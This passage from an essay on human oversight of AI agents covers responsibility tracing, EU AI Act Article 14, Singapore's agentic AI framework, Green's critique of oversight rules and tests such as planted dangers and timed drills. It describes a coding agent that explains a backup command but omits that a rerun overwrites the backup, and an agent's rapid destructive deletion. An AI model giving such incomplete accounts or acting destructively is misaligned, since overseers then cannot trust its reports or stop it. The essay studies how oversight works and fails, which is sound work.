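A system can track human reasons without anyone watching it. Those reasons can belong to designers or lawmakers as well as operators, and software can put them into effect. For example, a sandbox that keeps an agent out of production puts its designer's reasons into effect even when no one is monitoring it. Having a person approve each action doesn't ensure tracking, because someone who is tired may click "approve" without any reason. A system under human control also isn't necessarily good, since it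 can track the reasons of someone with bad aims.

The tracing condition is that people can trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation, even if that person was not in control at the last moment. A drunk driver can't drive safely, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, a user who turns off permission checks despite knowing the danger is responsible for what the agent later does unchecked.

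People other than the operator can also be responsible for a failure. Pilots can override the systems that steer airliners out of a collision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot has a duty to check beforehand that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. But the pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed to do their part, that person may be responsible. Designers have a duty to make the pilot's check possible.

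The dispute over PocketOS's token therefore affects who is responsible for the failure. If Railway offered narrower tokens and made the choice clear, whoever created a token for the whole account is partly responsible. The designers of the screen for creating tokens bear more of the responsibility if the choice was hard to see, as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab conceded. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single actor can make agents safe.

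A company can't satisfy the tracing condition just by putting one employee's name on every agent, because a name in a log shows only who clicked, not whether they understood the system or had any real choice. Without that understanding and choice, the employee is a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design those classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses it, to take.

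The 2024 text lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or ignore, override or reverse its output
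- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

The requirement that an agent stop in a safe state matters because stopping some tasks halfway would itself do harm. The requirement about automation bias is weaker, because a person can know about the bias and still miss most of what they are supposed to catch.

The list covers knowledge and power well but omits conflicts of interest like the developer's. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

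Whether Article 14 applies depends on what an agent is used for. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Article 14 would normally apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not to one that does routine coding for a small software company like PocketOS.

It also doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules days before many of them were due to take effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Machinery will no longer fall under the full high-risk rules, but *Regulation (EU)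 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has instead issued voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched it in January 2026 and revised it in May and June. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

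| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Scope | High-risk uses of AI | Any organization deploying agents in Singapore |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 |
| When a person approves | No general rule for each action | At checkpoints, such as before irreversible actions |
| Protection against automation bias | Overseers can stay aware of it | Training, and regular audits of overseers |

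IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is more specific than Article 14 about keeping oversight effective. It recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections or very fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping.

These numbers are easy to collect but, like the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, hard to interpret when dangerous requests are rare. A reviewer who knows the company is watching the rate could also make it look better by rejecting harmless requests.

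For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring the person to write a reason before approving or rejecting. Requiring a reason for both is important because, as Sterz and colleagues warn, people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad decision stand to avoid explaining themselves.

IMDA also recommends blocking an action by default when the supervisor is unreachable or no approval policy covers the action. This would help the night-shift operator, because an agent in a new situation would wait even if no one noticed.

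The framework divides responsibility among leaders, product teams, security teams and users. In one of its case studies, the accounting firm PwC uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. Staff check each draft, but a separate "use case owner" is accountable for ensuring suitable oversight, which makes it harder to put all the blame for an error on the person who checked the draft.

Another case study shows how difficult it is to give an overseer the right facts. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complex commands in plain language. In the example, a command copies a database into a backup file named after the day's date, and CodeBuddy correctly tells the user that the original database won't change. But it leaves out that a second run on the same day would overwrite the first backup. If that run failed because of a mistyped password, an empty file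 could replace a good copy.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if people can't do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. Green argued that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let vendors and government agencies avoid accountability for the harm the algorithms cause.

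The second step explains why a useless safeguard can be worse than none. An agency with no human reviewer has to defend the algorithm itself. Once it has a reviewer, it can promise that a person checks every decision, and blame that person when a decision goes wrong. Green made a similar point about companies in comments reported by the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), noting that people who review automated decisions about Gmail accounts have many cases and little time.

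Sterz and colleagues find mixed results, including cases where operators did catch a system's errors, so the first step is too sweeping if it means that people can never oversee AI well. They also describe a design in which the system produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. The system proceeds if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. Restricting people's choices this way made decisions more accurate on some tasks. The person in this design has a narrow job that they can do better than the system, instead of a general duty to look for mistakes.

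Green was writing about governments, whose algorithms often score or classify people. A private company using a coding agent has less need for the public review that Green recommends, but its approval prompts can give the same false reassurance.

### Evidence that oversight works

Green proposes that rules require proof that human oversight works. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence for its oversight plan, and then win public approval. The evidence would come from laboratory tests, then tests with the people who will do the job, then monitoring during use. The word "effectively" in Article 14 leaves room for a similar demand, and Sterz and colleagues read it as setting a minimum standard for oversight.

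For an agent, the evidence could include:

1. **A comparison with and without the person.** The company runs the same tasks with only the automated safeguards, then adds the overseer. If harm doesn't fall, the overseer isn't a safeguard layer.
2. **Planted dangers.** As in Anthropic's experiment, testers count how many planted dangers the overseer catches. They also count how many harmless actions the overseer refuses.
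3. **Timed drills.** Testers start a simulated failure and measure how long the overseer takes to stop the agent. A two-minute response is fine for a slow mistake and useless for a nine-second deletion.
4. **Repeats.** The company tests again when it changes the model, widens the agent's access or gives the overseer more agents.

Testers need roughly 100 planted actions to measure a catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If they plant one in every 100 requests, to keep dangers rare, the test requires 10,000 requests. A large company could spread those requests across many reviewers, but a small one would have to rely on tests by the agent's developer or pool its results with others. Someone independent should choose the planted actions, because easy ones would make any overseer look good.

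The rule also has to specify what happens after a bad result. If the operator with thirty agents fails the drill, the company could assign the operator fewer agents, delay the agents' irreversible actions or remove some of their access. If the company can keep the operator in place and change nothing, the rule has the effect Green warned about, and the operator will probably be blamed for the next accident.
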